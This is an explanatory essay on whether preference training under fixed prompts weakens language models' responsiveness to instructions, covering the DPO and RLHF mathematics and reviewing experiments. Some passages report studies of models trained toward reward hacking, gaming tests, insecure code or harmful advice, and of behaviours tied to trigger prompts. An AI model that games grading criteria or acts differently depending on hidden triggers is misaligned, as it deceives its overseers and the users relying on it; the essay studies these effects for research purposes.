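# Does preference training on fixed prompts erode a model's sensitivity to instructions?

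## How preference training works and what sensitivity to instructions means

Preference training is a stage in making an AI assistant. It comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to continue text from the web. In preference training, people or another AI model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training then makes answers like the marked ones more likely. This shapes much of what users notice about an assistant's manner, such as how long its answers are, how warm they sound, and whether they use bullet points.

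If the requests chosen for those comparisons never ask for a particular kind of answer, a model can learn from the labels that long answers beat short ones, even if none of the requests comes from a user who wants a short one. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way still writes a short answer when asked. The disagreement is hard to follow without understanding the training methods, which take only a little algebra to explain.

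### Prompts and probabilities

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. In a chat product, this often includes a system prompt, an instruction from the developer that comes before the user's message and that the user does not normally see. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model to be a friendly chatbot and always answer in the style of a pirate. Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and any earlier turns into one string, with markers showing who wrote each part, and the model continues the string. The system prompt therefore affects the answer in the same way as the user's message does, as earlier text on which the next word depends.

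Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole answer is a product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

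Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule for assigning probabilities to answers (the literature calls it a policy). The vertical bar reads "given". Instructions enter only through $x$, so sensitivity to instructions means how $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ changes when $x$ changes. For example, a model asked how to sleep better might produce a bulleted list nine times in ten. If "answer in one plain sentence" is added to $x$, the probability of a list should drop to almost nothing.

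### Training on answers and training on comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The data consist of prompts with a good answer attached, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. The loss falls as the model gives the demonstrated answer more probability. It covers only the tokens of the answer. Developers mask out the prompt, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to respond to requests and not to write them. SFT data contain no bad answers, and no term in the formula holds the model near its starting point. If each prompt comes with a single target and training runs long enough, the ideal solution puts all the probability on that target.

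Comparisons are often cheaper to collect than demonstrations: plenty of people who could not write a good sonnet can pick the better of two. The usual way to turn their choices into a training signal is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers typically build one by adding a small output layer to a language model. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ under prompt $x$ as

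$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers take each pair in the data, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, and minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$.

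The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and both answers share one prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score under a prompt therefore leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The comparisons show which answer is better under a given prompt, but they never directly compare one answer under two different prompts, as a lesson about *when* an answer is appropriate would.

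### The penalized objective and its optimum

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used all three steps to train its 2022 model InstructGPT, with roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. This recipe became the template for later models. Recipes in 2026 have more stages, and much of the added reinforcement learning rewards results that can be checked without anyone stating a preference, such as correct solutions in mathematics.

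A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well and read badly. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

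The inner average is over answers that $\pi$, the model being trained, generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model among answers the reward model can score accurately, and it guards against mode collapse, in which answers concentrate on one or a few of the many valid ones.

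Papers differ in which way $\beta$ runs. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) multiplies the KL term by $1/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ in its experiments means a weaker penalty. For example, a $\beta$ of 10 gives a penalty weight of 0.1.

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Divide by $-\beta$ and the task becomes a minimization, and a little rearranging turns the expression into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a constant that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions coincide. So the best $\pi$ is that distribution:

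$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward for one is a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours that answer by about 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so a slight preference in the data can become a near-certainty in the model.

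The solution holds separately for each prompt, because $Z(x)$ sums over answers to one prompt and no term links that prompt to any other. In principle, a model could reach the optimum on every training prompt and behave exactly like the reference model everywhere else. In a real network, however, the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so an update made on one prompt changes the probabilities on others by amounts the formula does not determine. The objective also averages only over prompts in $D$, so it does not constrain how the model responds to an instruction that never occurs there, and theory alone cannot determine that response.

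### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the model. With $g_\pi(x,y)$ as shorthand for $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the quantity that the KL divergence averages, the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

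$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards under the same prompt, and there the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that a developer can evaluate directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\, g_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

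The first term inside $\sigma$ measures how much the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Training widens the gap between the two terms. Each pair has the most effect on the model's updates while the model still ranks its answers in the wrong order, and the effect fades once the order is right by a good margin.

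DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely, because the rejected answer's probability falls further. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, describe this as a common side effect and trace it partly to pairs of nearly identical answers. In one pair from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one differs mainly in calling Dan the protagonist. Training a model to separate such similar answers can lower the probability of both, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. A DPO-trained model may therefore rank the pairs in its data correctly and still write a different kind of answer from either one in a pair.

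Because of these differences, it matters which method produced a result. SFT trains the model to imitate a target, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own current outputs and, in its standard form, penalizes drift. DPO has the same penalty built into its loss, but in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of answers, often from other models. A finding about one method is evidence about the others, though weaker evidence than it may look.

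### What counts as a fixed prompt

A fixed prompt asks for the same thing in every training comparison. In the simplest case, a developer puts the same system prompt above every pair of responses. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, did the equivalent with SFT, training each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs under a single instruction to judge whether the passage answers the search query.

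Fixed prompts are harder to notice in a dataset of many different questions where users never specify what kind of answer they want. One person asks about sleep, another about income tax, and the longer reply is labeled as preferred in pair after pair. The prompts vary in topic, but they are all alike with respect to length because none of them mentions it.

In both cases, at least two lessons fit the data equally well. The model could learn that longer answers are better, or that longer answers are better on prompts like these. No amount of similar data would distinguish the two lessons, but a few hundred pairs in which the prompt asks for brevity and the shorter answer is labeled as better would, because the first lesson predicts the wrong label for them.

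### Steerability and paraphrase sensitivity

A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt leaves the kind of answer open. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. This switch is an example of steerability, the extent to which behaviour changes when the *meaning* of the instruction changes. Users want models to be steerable, and a strong default does the vegan user no harm as long as a few words can override it.

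A model's default behaviour can be a poor guide to how easily instructions change it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) scores models from 1 to 5 on how far they endorse limitations on human rights, then measures how much the score moves between a system-level instruction that favours government power and one that favours individual rights. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default score, 2.27, but its score moved the most, coming close to 5 under the government-power instruction. Across models, the default score did not appear to predict how much the score moved, so measuring only the default after training gives little information about how a model will respond to instructions.

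Paraphrase sensitivity is the extent to which a model's behaviour changes when only the wording of an instruction changes. A model has this fault if it answers "Keep it under 100 words" with a short paragraph but "Use fewer than 100 words" with a page and a half, which helps no user. Current models have this fault. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes strong reactions to small changes of phrasing that keep the meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looks at models that grade other models' answers and finds that their verdicts agree poorly when the grading instructions are reworded. Human annotators rated the reworded instructions 76 out of 100 on average for asking for the same task, so a little of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning.

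Choi uses "instruction sensitivity" to mean paraphrase sensitivity, defined as the standard deviation of a model's task performance across rewordings of one instruction. SFT under a fixed instruction improved this measure in Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, lowering it by roughly 54 to 71%, with no clear change at 8 billion. We can't infer from these results whether the models became more or less steerable, because a model that had learned the task and ignored its instructions would perform identically under every rewording and score zero, the best possible score.

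### The question and three answers to it

A reference model may comply when someone asks for a short answer, a formal one, or the case for an unpopular view. Does it still comply as readily after training on comparisons that favour the opposite, all under a fixed prompt?

One view is that preference training shifts the model's default behaviour in every context and weakens its response to contrary instructions, as Dierking and colleagues report after one-sided training with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. A second view is that the behaviour becomes tied to the training prompt, which then works as a trigger, and appears more weakly or not at all without it. Riché and Warncke (2026) offer evidence for this from SFT in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. A third view is that instruction following survives post-training or even improves with it. Lambert writes that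 reinforcement learning tends to leave a model's general abilities intact, and cites Tülu 3, an open model that kept its performance across a broad set of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone.

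## The view that training under one context shifts the default everywhere

If every comparison in a dataset favours the longer answer and no prompt mentions length, then on this view the trained model will write longer answers to every kind of prompt, and users who ask for brevity will get it less often than before. The simplest form of this change is a prior shift, in which the odds of a given kind of answer change equally under every instruction.

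The argument for this view is that the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, but the reward and the KL penalty apply only to the training prompts. A model could therefore become long-winded on all other prompts without lowering its training score.

Some direct evidence suggests that a KL penalty computed on the training data does little to preserve behaviour elsewhere. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studies models deliberately given a known quirk, in this case a bias that appears only when a trigger is present. DPO preserved the models' domain knowledge better than SFT did, by 0.09 to 0.12 on the domain-knowledge score. Adding an explicit KL penalty to SFT, on the tokens of the training responses, had no measurable effect on that score, changing it by between −0.009 and +0.015 across three biases. The KL penalty implicit in the DPO loss therefore may not explain DPO's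 advantage. The explicit penalty did make SFT install the quirk more reliably. The test used only one penalty weight, so a heavier penalty might have preserved more knowledge.

### A worked example

A toy model with three coefficients is enough to show what a fixed prompt leaves undetermined. Reduce the choice to two answers, one long and one short, and write the log-odds of the long one as

$$z = \log\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})} = a + b\,u + g\,f$$

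Here $u$ is $+1$ if the prompt says "be detailed", $-1$ if it says "be brief" and 0 if it gives no instruction about length, and $f$ is 1 if the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $a$ is a general lean toward long answers, $b$ is the response to instructions, and $g$ is a lean that applies only when the training prompt is present. If the model starts at $a=0$, $b=2$, $g=0$, it writes a long answer 50% of the time with no instruction, 88% of the time under "be detailed" and 12% of the time under "be brief".

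Now train it on comparisons made under the fixed prompt, with no instruction about length. Every comparison has $u=0$ and $f=1$. Gradient descent changes each coefficient in proportion to how strongly $z$ depends on it, and the three dependences are

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial b} = u = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial g} = f = 1$$

So $b$ gets no gradient at all. The response to instructions neither weakens nor strengthens, because the data contain nothing about it.

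The optimum derived earlier gives the size of the change. Under the penalized objective, the log-odds rise by the reward gap between the two answers divided by $\beta$. With a gap of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by 3. A gap of 0.3 is a mild preference, since under the Bradley-Terry formula it corresponds to judges who pick the longer answer 57% of the time. But the comparisons determine only the sum $a+g$, which must come to 3, and the KL penalty depends on the same sum. How the rise divides between $a$ and $g$ makes no difference to the training objective and a great deal of difference to users elsewhere:

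| Where the rise of 3 goes | Training prompt, no instruction | Training prompt, "be brief" | Other prompt, no instruction | Other prompt, "be brief" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| All to $a$ | 95% | 73% | 95% | 73% |
| Half to $a$, half to $g$ | 95% | 73% | 82% | 38% |
| All to $g$ | 95% | 73% | 50% | 12% |

(The entries are the probability of a long answer.)

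If the whole rise goes into $a$, a user who asks for a short answer gets a long one 73% of the time, up from 12%, although $b$ is still 2. Switching from "be brief" to "be detailed" then raises the chance of a long answer by 26 percentage points, down from 76 before training, because the chance is high under either instruction. Steerability measured in behaviour therefore drops by two thirds, even though the part of the model that responds to instructions is undamaged.

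The columns for the training prompt are also identical in all three trained cases, so a developer who tests the model only under that prompt cannot tell whether the new default has spread.

With equal learning rates, $a$ and $g$ receive identical gradients and split the rise evenly, which gives the 38% in the table. A real model may represent the training prompt more or less prominently than this. If the feature $f$ has size $s$ instead of 1, the prompt-specific share of the rise is $s^2/(1+s^2)$. At $s=2$, this share is 80%, and long answers under "be brief" elsewhere reach only 20%. At $s=0.5$, the share is 20%, and long answers elsewhere reach 60%. The view that the default shifts everywhere assumes that most training prompts resemble the second case. There is some reason to think so. A bland system prompt has few distinctive features for the network to associate with a preference, and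 in a dataset of varied questions with no common system prompt, the training prompts may share only the fact that they are ordinary requests.

### How an update on one prompt reaches another

Real networks don't come with separate coefficients for the general and the prompt-specific lean, but the same question arises in terms of how similarly they represent different prompts. A formula by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests, describes one small step of training on prompt $x$ with answer $y$. The model's log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

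$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. $G(x,y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw outputs on the trained example. $K(x',x)$ measures how far the outputs on the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and $A(x')$ converts the result into log-probabilities. If $K$ is near zero, training on $x$ leaves $x'$ alone. If the two prompts depend on the weights in nearly the same way, they receive nearly the same push.

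Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the counterpart for reinforcement learning and splits $K$ into two parts. One part is the inner product of the feature vectors that the final layer receives in the two contexts. Whenever that product is positive, rewarding a token in one context pushes up the same token more than any other in the second context, whatever the second context contains. In the worked example, the features of a prompt are the triple $(1, u, f)$. The training prompt is $(1,0,1)$ and a request for brevity elsewhere is $(1,-1,0)$. Their cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both to length one) is 0.5, so half the rise carries over under the even split. Tomihari measured the average similarity between feature vectors from distinct samples in two small open models, and found 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.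 By this measure, a good part of any update would be common to many contexts.

The other part of $K$ depends on the gradients of the whole network and can distinguish between contexts, and Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on it. The analysis therefore establishes a push toward context-free change, but not that this push dominates. It also concerns single tokens, and a preference for long answers is not a preference for any particular token, so extending the analysis to answer length is an analogy.

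*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) probably has the purest fixed prompt in the literature. A model first learned an artificial language made up of several sub-languages, each generated by its own random process. A toy DPO run then favoured samples from one sub-language over samples from the others, and the prompt for every comparison was only the token that marks the start of a text. DPO changed the model's predictions in every sub-language, even when earlier text showed which one was in use. SFT had a narrower effect. The DPO result fits the view that training under one context shifts the default everywhere, but some of the change was damage, since DPO lowered the probability of the right symbols even in the favoured sub-language.

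### Signs of a constant shift inside trained models

If training mostly raises something like $a$, it should shift the model's activations (the numbers computed inside the network to produce each token) by roughly the same vector whatever the prompt.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) report this kind of shift for DPO in *D-STEER*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two public preference datasets, recorded its final-layer activations on held-out prompts before and after, and averaged the differences into one vector. The shifts on individual prompts were nearly parallel to this average, with most cosine similarities in the high 0.9s. Adding a vector of this kind to the original model's activations moved its behaviour toward that of the trained model, and subtracting the average from the trained model's activations approximately restored the original. *A Mechanistic Understanding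 of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had also found a consistent linear offset in GPT-2 after DPO against toxic text.

Raina and colleagues go further and conclude that DPO as such amounts to adding one fixed vector, but their derivation doesn't support a claim that strong. It rests on an identity for the choice between two particular next tokens, and the direction in that identity changes whenever the pair of tokens changes, as Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer*. For whole answers, the identity holds exactly only where the two answers first diverge. Assuming a common direction across many examples is a further approximation, and a fixed vector cannot represent arbitrary context-dependent behaviour. The measured similarities are also compatible with a large common shift plus small prompt-specific shifts, and the small shifts could determine whether the model obeys an instruction.

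The evidence from SFT is better. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. In one task, the model learned to always choose the risky option or always choose the safe one. They examined the vectors that the add-on contributed at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all lay along one line. A single vector, trained directly and added to the activations, matched or beat the full LoRA on most tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reproduced LoRA-trained behaviour with one vector.

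*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study averaged the change in activations caused by fine-tuning over the opening tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and found that this average contained readable information about the fine-tuning topic. When a scaled copy of the change was added to its activations, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks. The study attributes this constant shift to what the training samples have in common. If this is right, preference data that favours the same kind of answer in every pair could cause a similar shift. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the shift.

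A constant change in activations need not produce a constant change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues also trained a single vector to make the model take risks only when a trigger was present. They added it at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still behaved differently in the two cases on new examples of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it has an effect only when the trigger is among them. Activation measurements can make a shift in the model's prior plausible, but confirming it requires testing behaviour under contrary instructions.

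### What one-sided training did to three models

Dierking and colleagues ran the most direct behavioural test. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two actions that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question, about tolerance for uncertainty, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for twelve runs per setup. They applied SFT to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, here with constructed labels in place of human ones) to Llama. They trained on 1,417 questions, holding back all questions about work and family and a third of the rest for testing.

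Every training question used the same system prompt, which introduces a questionnaire about cultural values and ends its guidance on content with "Answer according to the perspective you would normally take." It favours neither side, so this is a fixed prompt in the strict sense. In the steering tests, the system prompt instead contains a principle, such as that individual autonomy comes first, and an instruction to always follow it, whatever the model would otherwise recommend. Each question is tested under two principles, one for each side, and counts as steerable only if the model gives the requested action the higher probability under both.

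Llama's steerability was 88% before training. After three passes of SFT through the training questions, it chose the trained side by default on essentially all held-out questions. Its steerability fell to 0.9%, so it picked that side no matter which principle it had been told to follow. On work and family questions, the default was 99% and steerability was about 1%, almost the same as on new questions about familiar topics. The models had therefore learned more than a set of answers about particular topics. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma followed the same pattern.

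"SFT" is a slightly misleading label for the Llama and Gemma runs. Their loss normalizes over the two options, which makes it

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the action on the trained side and $y_r$ the other. This is the DPO loss at $\beta=1$ with the reference model left out. The runs are therefore closer to preference training than their name suggests, and they show what comparisons do when no penalty holds the model back. GPT-4.1 mini received ordinary SFT through OpenAI's service.

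The effects were milder when the models answered in their own words. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. Llama's default answers moved from 4.00 to 6.09, toward the trained side, although it was trained only on multiple-choice questions. Told to argue for the opposite side, it scored 6.28 for compliance before training, 4.89 after 1,314 updates and 5.12 at the end. Its prose still leaned toward the requested side at a point when it almost never chose the opposing action on instruction (0.7% steerability). GPT-4.1 mini's compliance in free text stayed high until the last two checkpoints, when it fell. A multiple-choice test overstates how much a user would notice in conversation.

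### More pressure, and an exception

In the worked example, any positive $a$ makes the trained side the more likely default on a neutral question, but an instruction to take the other side fails only once $a$ exceeds $b$. A moderate shift should therefore change nearly every default and leave most questions steerable. DPO produced this pattern. The default was almost entirely on the trained side at every penalty weight $\beta$ from 2 to 0.05 (Dierking and colleagues report the reciprocal of $\beta$ as defined earlier), while steerability stayed above 80% at a weight of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. A developer who keeps a strong penalty may therefore get the new default with only a modest loss of steerability. Defaults would also change before steerability fell if $b$ were slowly shrinking, so this order doesn't prove that the model's underlying response to instructions is intact.

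The RLHF results fit this view less well. The default again shifted more under weaker penalties, with the trained side winning on 52% of questions at a weight of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 92% at 0.001. In multiple choice, steerability fell during training at every weight, and faster at weaker penalties. In free text, however, the loss depended on how long training had run, and if anything a strong penalty made it worse. Compliance started at 6.28 and fell to 5.38 at a weight of 0.001, where the default had moved almost completely to the trained side. It fell further, to 4.31, at a weight of 0.1, where the default had barely moved, so a shift in the default cannot explain that loss.

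A likely reason is how the researchers simplified RLHF. To avoid sampling answers, they computed both the reward and the KL penalty over the two option sentences alone. The penalty therefore restrains only the odds between those two sentences, and the model can drift toward other outputs. At a weight of 0.1, it gave the two answer letters only 13% of its probability, compared with 91 to 95% in the base model, and 31% of its free-text answers were malformed. Some of the steerability loss in these runs is probably general degradation from training that left most of the model's behaviour unconstrained. Standard RLHF, which penalizes drift over everything the model writes, might do less harm.

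The labels shifted the default even when they were not unanimous. When the researchers reversed the labels on a random quarter of the training questions, the reward models still scored the majority side higher on nearly all questions. At the weakest penalty, 93% of defaults ended up on that side, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, 70% of defaults ended up on the majority side.

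Steerability fell less in a replication that used survey questions from the Pew Research Center, with the majority positions of opposed demographic groups as the two sides. SFT reduced Llama's steerability from 46% to 31% on political questions and from 42% to 32% on religious ones, though only 50 religious questions were available for testing. Llama was already hard to steer on these topics before SFT, so its steerability had less room to fall.

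Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between runs. Some trained models also put little probability on the letters A and B, which makes comparing the two letters unreliable. The main SFT result still holds in the six Llama runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, with steerability of at most 0.9%.

### Where the experiment leaves the question open

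The experiment shows that a default can spread to new topics and a new answer format. It is less clear whether it spreads to new *contexts*, because the default tests reused the training system prompt, word for word in multiple choice and without its last sentence in free text. They therefore measured $a+g$, which is the same however the rise is divided between $a$ and $g$. The steering tests are more informative because they replaced much of the prompt. In multiple choice, the steering prompt kept the opening sentence about a questionnaire, and steerability almost disappeared. In free text, nearly the whole prompt was rewritten, and much of the steerability remained. Part of the preference may have been tied to the training prompt, although the change of format could also explain the difference.

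A critic could accept every number in the experiment and still raise a more basic objection to blaming fixed prompts, which is that the models simply learned from training that one side was right. No training comparison carried an instruction about which side to take, and in the main runs every comparison favoured the same side. The worked example suggests that these two features have different effects, and that the one-sided labels push $a$ up. If judges had preferred long answers to half the questions and short answers to the other half, training would not have pushed $a$ in either direction, however rigid the prompt. The missing instructions matter because comparisons that asked for brevity and rewarded it would have lowered $a$ and raised $b$ as soon as the model began to ignore such requests.

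The runs with reversed labels partly separate the two causes. The prompt stayed fixed while the labels became less one-sided, and at a 55 to 45 split the default moved less, which is evidence that lopsided labels cause much of the shift. No run kept the lopsided defaults while adding comparisons under contrary instructions. Dierking and colleagues restored most of the lost steerability with further training on questions that state a principle, but that training drew equally on both sides, so it changed the balance of the data as well as the instructions.

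## The view that a fixed prompt becomes a trigger for the trained behaviour

A model can learn from the prompt itself when it stays the same throughout training. On this view, the model learns to give the preferred kind of answer mainly when that prompt or a similar one is present. In the worked example, most of the rise would be in $g$, the prompt-specific lean.

Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization. They define a behaviour as conditionalized on a pattern if training makes it substantially stronger under prompts that contain the pattern than across a diverse set of prompts without it. This definition allows some spread to prompts without the pattern, so this view and the previous one differ mostly in how much the behaviour spreads.

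One reason to expect a large prompt-specific share is that language models represent the format of a prompt very strongly. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, studied small models acting as agents in a text-based household game, and wrote each situation in several formats, including XML-style tags and ordinary prose. Before any fine-tuning, the models' internal representations of different situations in one format had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. For the same situation in two formats, the average was only 0.38 to 0.55. If an update travels between prompts according to how similar their representations are, it should reach other prompts in the same format almost in full and prompts in another format much less. (Two bland system prompts differ less than tags and prose do, so the contrast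 is probably milder in a chat product.)

The other reason is that developers rarely train on one dataset alone. If the comparisons under the fixed prompt favour long answers, while the rest of the training data keeps answers at their old length, the only solution that fits all the data has $a$ at zero and the whole rise in $g$. The fixed prompt then becomes a trigger for long answers.

### An early sign from prompt templates

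The first clear evidence came from safety research. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model with SFT on harmless grade-school maths problems. They measured how often the model gave a fully harmful answer to 400 harmful requests. They varied the template, the fixed text around each question, separately in training and testing.

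| Template in training | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain chat | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

(Alpaca is a popular fine-tuning dataset with its own standard wording. The safety prompt is the one Meta recommended for Llama 2. Figures for the trained models average three runs.)

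In every column, the model trained with the test template did worst, but some of the damage also appeared with other templates. A model trained with the safety prompt and tested with the Alpaca wording gave harmful answers 19% of the time, about four times the original rate. The maths skill depended less on the template. When tested with the safety prompt, the model trained on plain chat solved 30% of the problems, compared with 34% for the model trained with that prompt and 7% before fine-tuning.

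The last column is the most relevant to sensitivity to instructions. When tested with the safety prompt, models trained without it gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, while the model trained with it did so 18% of the time. Repeating the instruction throughout a dataset of maths problems, where it was irrelevant to the answers, seems to have weakened its effect. Lyu and colleagues recommended fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only afterwards.

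Their experiment can't show how much of the gap between templates comes from the change of text alone, because the safety prompt also contains an instruction. Later researchers separated the two effects and found the same dependence on training context for traits as varied as speaking French and giving dangerous advice.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour

Riché and Warncke studied inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default, then remove the prompt after training. They suspected that some of the benefit came just from changing the prompt between training and use. As a control, they used a fixed prompt unrelated to the trait, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" or "You are Elizabeth, a perfume designer in New York". If a trait learned under such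 a prompt fades when the prompt is removed, the prompt's content can't be the reason.

They replicated and extended seven setups from two earlier papers, all with SFT.

| Setup | What the data taught | Irrelevant prompt weakened a trait elsewhere | Rephrasing restored a suppressed trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | Maths answers in Spanish, all in capitals | No, the opposite | Strong |
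| Bad medical advice | Harmful health advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Code with security flaws | Moderate | Strong |
| School of Reward Hacking | Gaming the user's grading criteria | Moderate | Strong |
| MBPP | Python solutions that game the tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Change My View | Persuasive forum replies, some toxic | Moderate | Inconclusive |

(The entries are Riché and Warncke's own ratings of the evidence.)

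The effect was clearest in trait distillation, which used about 10,000 training answers written in two styles at once. Irrelevant prompts partly or wholly suppressed some of the traits when the test used a neutral prefix, and completely suppressed both when it used no prefix. More training data made the suppression stronger here, which counts against the hope that scale will remove the effect, although the Spanish setup showed no clear trend with the amount of data.

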